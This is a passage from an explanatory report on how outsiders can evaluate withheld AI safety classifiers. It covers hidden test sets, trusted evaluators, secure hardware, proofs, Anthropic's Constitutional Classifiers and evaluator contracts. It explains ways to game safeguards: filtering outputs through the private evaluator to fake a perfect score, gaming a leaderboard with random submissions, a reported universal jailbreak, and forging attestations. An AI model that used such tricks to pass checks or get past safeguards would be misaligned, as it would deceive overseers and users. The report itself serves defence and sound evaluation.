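| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

The same page calls the demo a sample of the official test, which would mean a tenth of the secret prompts were public. This is probably a mistake, because both the paper and MLCommons' announcement say the demo comes from the practice set.

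The random division makes it possible to detect memorisation. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of the practice prompts (120) and 2% of the official ones (240), the developer has probably tuned it to the practice prompts, because chance would almost never produce such a gap. For a single kind of harm, the same rates would mean 10 harmful answers against 20, which could be chance.

A developer can also do well on both halves by learning the common style of the prompts, most of which came from three suppliers. The suppliers could write several variants of one prompt, and a random split can put variants of the same prompt in both halves. Good official results therefore show that a chatbot has not merely memorised the practice prompts, but not that it would handle real users equally well.

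MLCommons sends the official prompts through developers' APIs, where the developers could see them, so it relies partly on rules to prevent abuse. Developers cannot advertise a result if they change the system's safeguards after the test, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban. They must also mark results from retired versions as obsolete.

The private evaluator is itself a withheld safety classifier, made up of several models whose verdicts MLCommons combines. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer with access to it could use it to filter a chatbot's answers. The filter would block every answer the evaluator would flag as harmful, so the chatbot would get a perfect score while still giving the harmful answers that the evaluator misses.

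The evaluator's errors affect the grades. MLCommons designed it to miss few harmful answers, which means it also flags many harmless ones. The top grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% harmful answers, or 12 in 12,000. If the evaluator wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to give about 120 harmful answers and miss the top grade. These errors affect the other grades less because those grades compare a chatbot with a reference system that the same evaluator has judged.

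A similar division into practice and official items could work for safety classifiers, but AILuminate's prompts would not be enough. They all represent malicious or vulnerable users, so they could help measure how many dangerous requests a classifier misses, but not how many harmless ones it blocks. A hidden test for classifiers would also need harmless near misses like those in HateCheck.

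## Testing by a trusted evaluator on private data

MLCommons sends its hidden prompts to the developers' own services, where the developers could record them. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for a working copy of the classifier and running it on its own computers. This keeps the test data from the developer and the classifier from the public, but both have to trust the evaluator.

### How the exchange works

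NIST, the American government's standards institute, tests commercial face-analysis software in this way. Its procedure for software that estimates a person's age from a photograph has five steps:

1. The developer signs an agreement and builds its software to a published specification, so that NIST can run it as a sealed program.
2. The developer runs the software on a validation package, which lets NIST check that it gives the same output on both sides' computers.
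3. The developer encrypts and signs the files and sends them to NIST.
4. NIST runs the software on photographs that it keeps private and compares the estimates with people's real ages.
5. NIST publishes the error rates of all the entries in the same form.

Entry is free, and developers from any country can take part. Without the second step, a faulty installation could look like poor accuracy.

If the test data are illegal or private, the evaluator also has to stop the program from leaking them. A program with an internet connection could send the images to its developer, and one that returns free text could hide information in its answers. The safest approach is to run the program offline and release only totals.

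Some competitions hand out the test items without their labels and ask for predictions instead of programs. The organisers of a 2025 contest on the quality of face images began this way, but people raised concerns that the labels might leak. In *Updated evaluation scheme for the Testing Phase*, the organisers told participants to submit their models, which would run on the contest's server. Existing software such as EvalAI can take a submitted program, run it in a fresh container (an isolated environment) and score it.

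### Face recognition and age estimation

NIST's best-known report of this kind is its 2019 study of face recognition and demographics. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry, on about 18 million photographs from government files. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white.

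Researchers had already found racial bias in a few face-analysis products. NIST's report showed how common the bias was across the industry and that it was avoidable. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such bias between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data were part of the cause. Nobody has published a comparison like this for CSAM classifiers.

The age-estimation tests are closer to child safety, since some classifiers for abuse images combine an age estimate with a nudity detector. In NIST's first study of such software, in 2014, the best algorithm estimated 67% of people's ages to within five years. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested six newer algorithms in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. One test imitated a shop that asks for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. The most important error in that test is judging an underage customer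 to be 25 or older. NIST calls this a false positive, although it is closer to what this reference calls a miss. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*, the false positive rate on one set of photographs ranged from 4.7% for Incode's software to 35.3% for Neurotechnology's.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest rate in a later NIST update was 1.7%, with a margin of error of one point. The software has probably improved, but the lowest score also tends to fall simply because more companies enter. NIST's photographs mostly show faces looking at a camera, so the results may not apply to abuse images where the face is turned away or hidden.

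### Private mail and patient records

Email is as private as messages on a social network, and spam filters are like safety classifiers in that people try to evade both. In 2005, Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam organised a test of spam filters for TREC, NIST's annual programme on text search. They used eight collections of email, gave five to the participants and kept three private. Twelve groups sent in 44 filters, which the organisers ran on the private mail.

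A shared toolkit gave each filter one message at a time, in order of arrival, and revealed the right answer after each classification. The test therefore measured how well a filter learned from corrections. An evaluator could test a safety classifier the same way if the platform keeps updating it with moderators' decisions.

Medical researchers call the approach "model to data". In a competition called the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, teams trained and tested programs on 144,231 mammograms from American women without seeing the private images. The organisers then ran the best programs on 166,578 examinations from Sweden. Thomas Schaffter and colleagues published the results in March 2020, two months after Google's breast-cancer paper. These were the false-positive rates when the best program's recall was set equal to the radiologists':

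| | Best single program | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.8% | 9.5% |
| Sweden | 18.8% | 1.5% |

Google had reported that its model raised fewer false alarms than doctors did. The DREAM results don't contradict this, because they concern other models and other patients, but the best of the many programs competing in DREAM raised far more false alarms than radiologists did. Combining the leading programs with the American radiologists' judgements gave a false-alarm rate of 8.0%, slightly lower than the radiologists' rate alone.

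### Abuse images at Brazil's Federal Police

Brazil's Federal Police already run something close to a closed evaluation server for child abuse images. *CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira et al., 2026) describes how they let researchers test classifiers on a collection called RCPD. Researchers send code or a finished program, authorised staff run it on the police's computers, and the researchers get back only the results. RCPD has 2,138 images: 836 of abuse, 286 of adult pornography and 1,016 harmless ones, half of which show no people.

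Few other collections have served as shared tests. Caetano and colleagues list 13 collections that contain real abuse images, 11 of which appear in only one study each. Seven studies have used RCPD, partly because its creators published contact details and requirements for submitted programs.

*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compares its classifier with earlier results on RCPD. One of the earlier classifiers comes from *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which presents a protocol for building classifiers with as little contact as possible between the model and illegal images.

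| Classifier | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| NuDetective, an older forensic tool that looks for bare skin | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| LED | 57.2% | 75.3% |
| Model by RCPD's creators, 2018 | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Coelho and colleagues | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| Ernesto and colleagues | 87.5% | 88.6% |

NuDetective missed almost six in ten of the abuse images, which matters to investigators who rely on a tool like it to search a suspect's computer.

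The rows may not be fully comparable, though. Recall, precision and overall accuracy together determine the share of test images that were abusive. The published figures imply a share of about 61% for NuDetective and 31% for the 2018 model, but the true share in RCPD is 39%. The researchers may have used different parts of the collection or averaged their results differently. An evaluator that calculated every result the same way would avoid this problem.

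RCPD is also easy in one respect, because a classifier can score well on it without judging age. A perfect nudity detector that ignored age would flag all 836 abuse images and, wrongly, the 286 pornographic ones, so its recall would be 100% and its false-positive rate 22%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless images it passes, would be 89%. Ernesto and colleagues got 90.5% in one experiment using only the output of a nudity model, and they suggest that the mix of images may favour such models. A classifier that relied on nudity would be nearly useless on a website full of legal pornography.

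The people in RCPD are mostly light-skinned, which Ernesto and colleagues say does not reflect the victims of child sexual abuse in Brazil. A test on these images could easily fail to reveal a racial gap like the one in OpenAI's card. Keeping a test set private protects it from developers, but it also makes faults like this harder for outsiders to find, so the evaluator should at least publish a description of what the set contains.

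### The proposal for a closed evaluation server

In April 2026, François and colleagues proposed a similar service for the products that platforms buy. NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, would keep a set of verified images and run developers' classifiers on it. Developers would get results broken down by content type, demographic group and image origin.

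Neither organisation appears to have opened such a server by early December. Britain considered independent tests as part of a scheme for approving detection tools. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed an audit of every tool, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage. In May 2026 Ofcom recommended audits and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit can examine how a developer tested its classifier, but it does not measure the classifier's performance on data the developer has never seen.

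The first obstacle is that a body legally allowed to hold abuse images for investigations, or for removing them from the internet, may not be allowed to use them to test commercial products. Britain has begun to change its law to allow a related kind of test, which checks whether image generators can produce abuse images. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to carry out these tests. The bill became law in April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but whether the legal protection will cover tests of classifiers depends on the regulations ministers make.

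The submitted classifiers need protection too. Ernesto and colleagues warn that people may be able to reconstruct sensitive information from a model trained on abuse images, and argue that nobody should release such models publicly. A server that held every vendor's classifier would also be an attractive target for thieves.

The test set has to be large, although much of it can be inexpensive to collect. RCPD has 1,302 images that are not abusive. If a classifier flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.2%, which would mean 2,000 false alarms on a million harmless uploads. An evaluator would need about 30,000 harmless images, with none flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. These images are legal to collect, but the evaluator must keep them private so that developers cannot train on them. Tests on this scale are possible, since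 one Spanish collection in Caetano and colleagues' list has about 2.2 million images, of which 5,000 show abuse.

As with public test sets, the labels are a problem because definitions differ. RCPD counts an image as abusive only if it shows a child of 13 or younger and either nudity or sexual activity. American law protects everyone under 18, so a classifier built to follow that law could lose points in Brazil for correctly flagging pictures of 15-year-olds. A server for testing international products would need labels detailed enough to apply several definitions to the same images.

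The test would also need images that the developers haven't already used. Ofcom's annexes on test data discuss how to reduce the risk of such overlap and how to keep a collection up to date. This is a particular problem for NCMEC because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on NCMEC's past cases. NCMEC could set aside newer cases for the server. But it would still be comparing a classifier it had helped to build with competing ones, so the IWF or a public body might be a better choice for that test.

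*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives some guidance on who should run such tests. The study looked at nine auditing regimes, including aviation and medical software, and found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, the possible harm was severe and the market was concentrated. All three conditions apply to classifiers for abuse images. But the study describes what regulators do and did not measure whether it works.

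Finally, the work can harm the people who do it. A server can reuse labels from closed cases so staff need not look at every image again, but somebody may still have to look at the errors to understand them. In Ernesto and colleagues' study, a police expert examined how the nudity model grouped the images and noticed that it placed girls in swimwear near adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away, which a table of error rates would not have shown. Readers can't inspect such errors themselves. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024), which used images from a Polish hotline, could include only examples of false alarms.

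Legal substitutes avoid most of these difficulties but test something different. *Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery* describes a model that recognises types of room, which may help identify abuse images. Brazilian police experts evaluated the model on real abuse material, and the results showed notable differences between that material and the public pictures that such models usually learn from. Caetano and colleagues have published the body positions and lists of objects from 1,630 of RCPD's images, without the images themselves. These data help researchers develop new methods, but they cannot be used to test a commercial classifier that needs images as input.

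A new NIST programme may offer another route. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it will run submitted models on private data, including data from outside owners, and publish the results. Testing was due to begin in summer 2026 with tasks in quantum physics, genomics and video. None of these tasks involves safety classifiers, but a child-safety organisation could build on the programme's procedures.

### How repeated submissions spoil a hidden set

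Even if no item leaks, developers learn something about the hidden set from every published score. Suppose the set has 1,000 items and a classifier's true accuracy is 90%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. A single score is therefore usually within two points of the true accuracy.

Now suppose that developers submit 100 classifiers, all with a true accuracy of 90% and with independent errors. Some will be lucky. The best of 100 random scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to have an accuracy of 92.4%. The size of this error depends on the number of entries and the number of items:

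| Entries | Best score too high by, 1,000 items | Best score too high by, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

In practice, different versions of a classifier make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller than in the table. Ernesto and colleagues' results are consistent with this effect. They tried every combination of seven component models and chose the one with the best balanced accuracy on their validation images, 91.9%. The same combination scored 87.0% on the images they had set aside, of which there were only about 430. Luck in the selection probably explains part of the drop, but the set-aside images may also have been harder.

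A developer can do more damage by using the scores deliberately. For example, a developer could submit 100 programs that answer "harmful" or "harmless" at random, but always give the same answer to the same item. Each will get about half of the 1,000 items right. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined program will score about 60% on the hidden set, although its answers have nothing to do with harm and it would score about 50% on new data.

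The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. NIST accepts a new age-estimation algorithm from each developer at most once every four months, so a developer that wanted 100 attempts would need 33 years. A developer could try to enter under several names, which is one reason to require signed agreements.

Evaluators can also reveal less by rounding the scores, or by publishing a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, gives participants feedback on one set of items and decides the final ranking on another. Evaluators of safety classifiers could do the same, replace some items each year, and publish how many attempts each developer has made.

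The limits make it harder for developers to fix a racial gap, because they need to know whether each change has helped and get only one score every four months. A separate practice set on the same server would let them test more often without compromising the official test set.

### Secure hardware

All these arrangements require both sides to trust the evaluator's staff and computers. Secure hardware can reduce that need. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The processor also calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip of that type should have. This signed statement is called an attestation.

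The developer would encrypt its classifier and send it to the protected area, and the evaluator would do the same with the labelled data. The program inside would decrypt both, calculate the error rates and delete everything else. The attestation would show which classifier, data and scoring program produced the result. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, called Attestable Audits, and used it to run standard benchmarks on the language model Llama 3.1.

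The protection usually adds little delay. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured it on Nvidia's H100 processors in 2024 and found that most typical queries to a language model took less than 7% longer. The equipment and specialist setup cost more than an ordinary test, but a classifier is usually much smaller than the models in these experiments.

This hardware is weakest against someone with physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. A dishonest owner of the computer could then forge a result or read the protected data. Abuse images should therefore stay on computers in the trusted body's own building. This is probably also legally necessary, because encrypting an illegal image doesn't make it legal to send to a company.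 The hardware would then mainly protect the developer's classifier from the evaluator.

### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can use a cryptographic proof instead of a special chip. It first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the classifier's weights without revealing them. It then runs the classifier on the test items and calculates a proof that the committed weights produced the reported answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so it is called a zero-knowledge proof. Tobin South and colleagues showed in 2024 how to combine such proofs into a certificate for a model's accuracy on a whole data set.

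This would stop the kind of cheating that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which a developer sometimes returns the answer to a different input. It would also let OpenAI prove its moderation model's results on the 1,680 public texts without releasing the model, so readers would no longer have to trust the reported figures or query the service themselves.

Proofs are much less useful when the test data is hidden, because whoever computes the proof needs both the weights and the test items. If the developer computes it, the developer sees the test. If the evaluator computes it, the evaluator has to hold the classifier, as in an ordinary closed test, and the proof only helps to convince other people that the evaluator ran the test honestly.

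Proofs also take far longer to calculate than the answers. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,680 texts would take 17.5 days on the same equipment. That is practical for an annual test but not for checking every upload to a social network. Smaller classifiers need less time, and the methods are getting faster. A 2025 system called ZKTorch was up to six times as fast as an earlier general-purpose one.

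Neither technique verifies that the labels are right or that the test items resemble real uploads, so a proof of 95% accuracy can be valid even when the test set is bad.

### Checking that the tested classifier is the one in use

A developer could submit its best classifier to an evaluator and sell a cheaper one, or update the product a month later. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the age-estimation algorithms that NIST tested as prototypes, so even an honest developer's product may differ from the version it submitted.

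With secure hardware, a live service could attach an attestation to its answers, and customers could check that the fingerprint matches the tested version. A cheaper method needs no special equipment. The evaluator keeps the tested copy, a customer saves a few hundred inputs with the live service's scores, and the evaluator runs the copy on the same inputs. If the scores differ by more than rounding, the developer has changed the classifier or its settings. This works for abuse-image classifiers too, because the customer can use harmless pictures, and a different model would almost certainly score some of them differently.

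## Releasing the method or a substitute model

A developer that won't give its classifier even to a trusted evaluator can still publish something related to it. It could describe how it built the classifier, release a different model that does a similar job, or publish the classifier's scores for a large public collection of text. Outsiders can test something different in each case:

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can test | What they still can't learn |
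|---|---|---|
| The recipe | Whether the method works for other people | The error rates of the developer's own classifier |
| A separate open model | That model's error rates on any data | How often the withheld classifier makes the same errors |
| Scores for a public collection | The withheld classifier's error rates on that collection | Its error rates on anything else |

### Anthropic's recipe

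Anthropic uses what it calls Constitutional Classifiers to stop its chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It withholds the classifiers but has published the method. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version, which takes roughly four steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
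2. Have a language model that isn't trained to refuse write questions and answers for every category, both harmful and harmless.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards). Add a pool of ordinary harmless questions.
4. Train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request. The other scores Claude's answer as it appears, so it can stop the answer partway through.

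*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude with the classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while refusing few more ordinary requests than it did without them.

A team that rebuilt the system could test whether written rules and synthetic examples are enough to train a good classifier. It could also check the paper's trends, for example that larger classifiers and more training data stop more attacks. If the rebuilt classifier worked well, that would show that the method doesn't depend on something only Anthropic has. Poor performance would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be either the method or the rebuild, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details for security.

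Neither result would reveal the error rates of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic made them by fine-tuning Claude models, which outsiders cannot download, and measured refusals on real conversations with Claude. The method also leaves a lot of room for variation. An early prototype, with thresholds that favoured security, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version in the same paper, with a narrower constitution, more harmless examples and new thresholds, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

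The second version, from January 2026, is harder to rebuild. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a small classifier, called a probe, that first reads Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If a conversation looks suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the request and the answer together. Outsiders could build a similar probe for an open model, but not for Claude.

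Outsiders have tested the real classifiers by attacking them. In the first contest, which lasted two months, 183 active participants attacked the strict prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, and one team found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Nobody could have discovered this weakness from the published method alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the second version, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) also thank British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

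### A rebuild by another company

In July 2026 Astroware AI released two open-weight classifiers that follow Anthropic's general approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calls them the first open-weight implementation of that approach. The developers wrote a constitution with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and used it to generate about 1.26 million examples. For each harmful subcategory, they wrote harmless requests on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the classifiers would have to learn intent instead of keywords.

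The smaller model has only 0.8 billion parameters, but it averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public tests, higher than any other open classifier in the comparison. Its false-positive rate was 4.3% and its miss rate was 9.5%. This is good evidence that other people can make the general method work.

HaloGuard's results are weak evidence about Anthropic's classifiers. HaloGuard checks requests but not answers, follows a different constitution that covers many more kinds of harm, and was compared only with other open models. Its 4.3% also isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.38 points, because public tests contain many more harmless requests that look harmful than ordinary traffic does. The developers modeled some training prompts on existing benchmark material, so an independent test on new prompts would be useful, and anyone can run one because the weights are public.

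The developers report that they at first translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. They fixed this by translating harmless examples too. Anthropic's recipe also includes translation, so a team that followed it slightly differently could introduce errors that Anthropic's classifiers don't have, or avoid ones that they do.

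### OpenAI's substitute

OpenAI has an internal model called Safety Reasoner for judging whether content breaks a written policy. In October 2025 it released two open-weight models for the same kind of work, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but kept Safety Reasoner to itself. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares all three:

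| Model | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat | Accuracy, internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner (withheld) | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |

ToxicChat is a public collection of questions people asked a chatbot. On the two public sets, the open models match the internal one or trail it by up to two points. On OpenAI's internal test, they trail it by six to nine points.

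The internal test is difficult because each model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if its verdict is right under all of them. Small differences in accuracy on each policy therefore become larger differences in the final score. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, a model that was right 88% of the time on each policy would get credit for about 53% of the texts, and one that was right 86% of the time would get credit for about 47%.

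Outsiders can run the open models on the public sets, but they can't check Safety Reasoner's scores. They might not get exactly the same scores for the open models either, because the report doesn't include the instructions OpenAI used. These were its internal policies for the 2022 set and a short prompt based on some of those policies for ToxicChat.

### Equal scores, different errors

A reader might infer from 82.9% and 82.8% that the open models are good stand-ins for Safety Reasoner. F1 can't support this conclusion. It counts a miss the same as a false alarm, so a classifier with many of one and few of the other can get the same score as its opposite. This happened on the same 2022 set when Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tested Perspective and Llama Guard. They counted 522 harmful texts and 1,158 harmless ones. The published precision and recall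 imply roughly these counts:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 287 | 235 | 63 | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Llama Guard | 423 | 99 | 332 | 56% | 81% | 66% |

Perspective missed more than twice as many harmful texts as Llama Guard, which raised about five times as many false alarms. Llama Guard flagged about 400 more of the 1,680 texts, so the two must have disagreed on at least that many.

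Publishing precision and recall would reveal this kind of difference, but two classifiers can match on those as well and still make different errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are harmful, half of them in English and half in Spanish. Two classifiers get these (invented) results:

| | Harmful English posts found | Harmful Spanish posts found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
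| Withheld classifier | 48 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Open substitute | 32 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the withheld classifier and the substitute never make the same error, they disagree on 80 posts, of which 40 are harmful and 40 are harmless. Each flags 100 posts, but only 60 of these are the same. Someone who tested the substitute to learn about the withheld classifier would conclude that the withheld classifier works well in Spanish and badly in English, when the opposite is true.

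The same could be true of OpenAI's models. With an F1 score near 83% and about as many misses as false alarms, each model would make about 180 errors on the 2022 set. The open and internal models could then disagree on almost none of the texts or on as many as about 360. They may well make similar errors, since the same company built them for similar work, but the published averages don't show whether they do. OpenAI could show how often the models disagree on this set by publishing Safety Reasoner's label for each of the 1,680 texts.

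Even with a perfect copy of Safety Reasoner, outsiders could not measure how much harmful content gets through OpenAI's whole system. OpenAI says the model is too slow to check everything, so smaller, faster classifiers choose which content it checks. If those classifiers passed on 90% of harmful items and Safety Reasoner caught 90% of those, the system would catch only 81%. OpenAI also says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company's specialised classifier might be better than tests of the substitute suggest.

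### Where a substitute helps

A substitute is more useful for checking a result obtained with a withheld model than for evaluating the model itself. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find severe incivility in 13.8 million tweets. Readers can't download GPT-4.1, so the researchers trained and released an open classifier. On 1,695 human-labelled tweets, its F1 score was 0.796, compared with 0.835 for GPT-4.1. The researchers then repeated their main analysis with the open classifier and reported both sets of estimates side by side. This is a much better check than comparing the F1 scores, because it shows whether the finding changes when the classifier does.

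Failures often carry over from open models to closed ones, so a substitute can also help testers decide where to look for errors. A tester with limited query access could first search for mistakes on the open model, then submit the most revealing items to the withheld classifier. Only the results from the withheld classifier are evidence about how it performs.

### Publishing the scores

If a developer publishes its classifier's scores for a public collection, outsiders can measure the classifier's actual errors without running it. Suppose a collection has a million pages and the classifier flags 20,000. An outsider labels 500 of the flagged pages at random and finds that 400 are harmful, so precision is about 80% and about 16,000 of the flagged pages are harmful. The outsider then labels 2,000 random unflagged pages and finds 10 harmful ones. At that rate, the classifier missed about 4,900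 harmful pages among the 980,000 it didn't flag, so its recall is about 77%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 pages, and sampling error there alone means recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 86%.

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft have published scores like these for HarmFormer, a classifier that removes harmful web pages from training data. *SafeC4* provides the scores for pages from C4, a public web collection. Each page has three probabilities for each of five kinds of harm: that it is safe, that it discusses the harm without promoting it, and that it is toxic. An outsider can therefore try any threshold. But the pages are fixed and all in English, so the scores can't show how HarmFormer would handle new slang, another language or a deliberate attempt at evasion.

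Publishing scores on this scale also makes a classifier easier to copy, because people can train their own model on the scores. HarmFormer was trained on about 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. A developer worried about copying could instead publish scores for a few thousand pages, which would still be enough for a useful test.

### What full release adds

HarmFormer's developers have also released the model, which is available on Hugging Face along with scores for 60.8 million pages. Outsiders could use it to check the paper's two main results, an F1 score of 0.85 on the developers' own test and 0.73 on OpenAI's 2022 set. The first result needs checking more, because the test labels came from the same GPT-4o prompt as the training labels. It measures how closely HarmFormer's labels match those produced by that prompt, which scored 0.83 against human experts on 491 pages.

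Nobody appears to have published an independent test of HarmFormer. The model's page showed six recent downloads, compared with 981 for the scores. Open release makes outside testing possible, but someone still has to choose to do it.

Another open web filter has had such a test. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, using ratings from GPT-4o-mini, and released one of them. They favoured recall over precision to keep as much harmful text as possible out of their training data. The released classifier, SafeLM, doesn't seem to be exactly what they used, because they describe combining a smaller version with a separate language model and taking the higher of the two ratings. Even with the weights, someone checking the paper's filtering therefore needs to know which model the developers released.

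In August 2026, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that they had run SafeLM on a different web collection, which took about 579 GPU-hours. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate some of the flagged pages. Of 975 pages that SafeLM had given the worst rating, Claude agreed on only 2.7% and rated 61% harmless. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, chemical safety data sheets and computer code.

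The 2.7% understates SafeLM's precision, because pages with a true rating of 3 or 4 are also harmful. Even on a generous count, though, at most 39% of these pages were harmful. Claude's ratings may also be wrong, since no person checked them against the pages in this audit. The false alarms mattered little to Minder and colleagues, who were adding moral commentary to flagged pages rather than deleting them. A developer that deleted every flagged page would lose a lot of harmless text, and would want to know this before using the filter.

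Open filters also let researchers compare methods. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested several filtering strategies and found that all the rule-based and classifier-based ones removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. A developer that tested only its own filter, and only for overall accuracy, would probably have missed this pattern.

Minder and colleagues checked only pages rated 3 or higher, so their audit doesn't measure how much harmful text SafeLM misses. Anyone can now estimate that amount by labelling a random sample of the lower-rated pages, without the developers' permission.

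## Vetted evaluators and legal duties to show accuracy

Outsiders can measure a withheld classifier's error rates only if they have access to the classifier or its results. Developers sometimes grant this access by contract to people they have vetted, and the law sometimes requires them to grant it or to publish error rates themselves. OpenAI gives approved organisations access to its CSAM classifier to find abuse images, not to report on the classifier. A contract with an evaluator must also settle who does the work, what they may see, who pays, what they may publish and how long the developer has to respond before publication.

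### What the contract decides

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives such terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is sending staff to work inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but a developer that can veto individuals can also keep out its harshest critics. An evaluator could make this harder by publishing how many people the developer turned down.

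Transluce's staff may use a few models and read selected tests and records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An evaluator testing a classifier would most need to request a random sample of everything the classifier has scored. If the developer supplies only flagged items, the evaluator can measure precision but not recall.

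The evaluator also needs the right version, because results for an early version might not apply to the product. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given outside testers both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch.

Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Refusing payment avoids that problem, but only groups with generous donors can afford to work for nothing. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms,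 requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly audits. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row.

The right to publish matters most. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. They also treated the output of unreleased models, and even the contract's terms, as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved several detailed reports.

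A developer's veto over publication can distort the public record even if every test is honest. Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is 20% and five evaluators each test it on 100 harmful items. Their results will differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 15% on average. If the developer lets only that evaluator publish, readers will see only the lowest result.

Transluce has better terms. It controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions.

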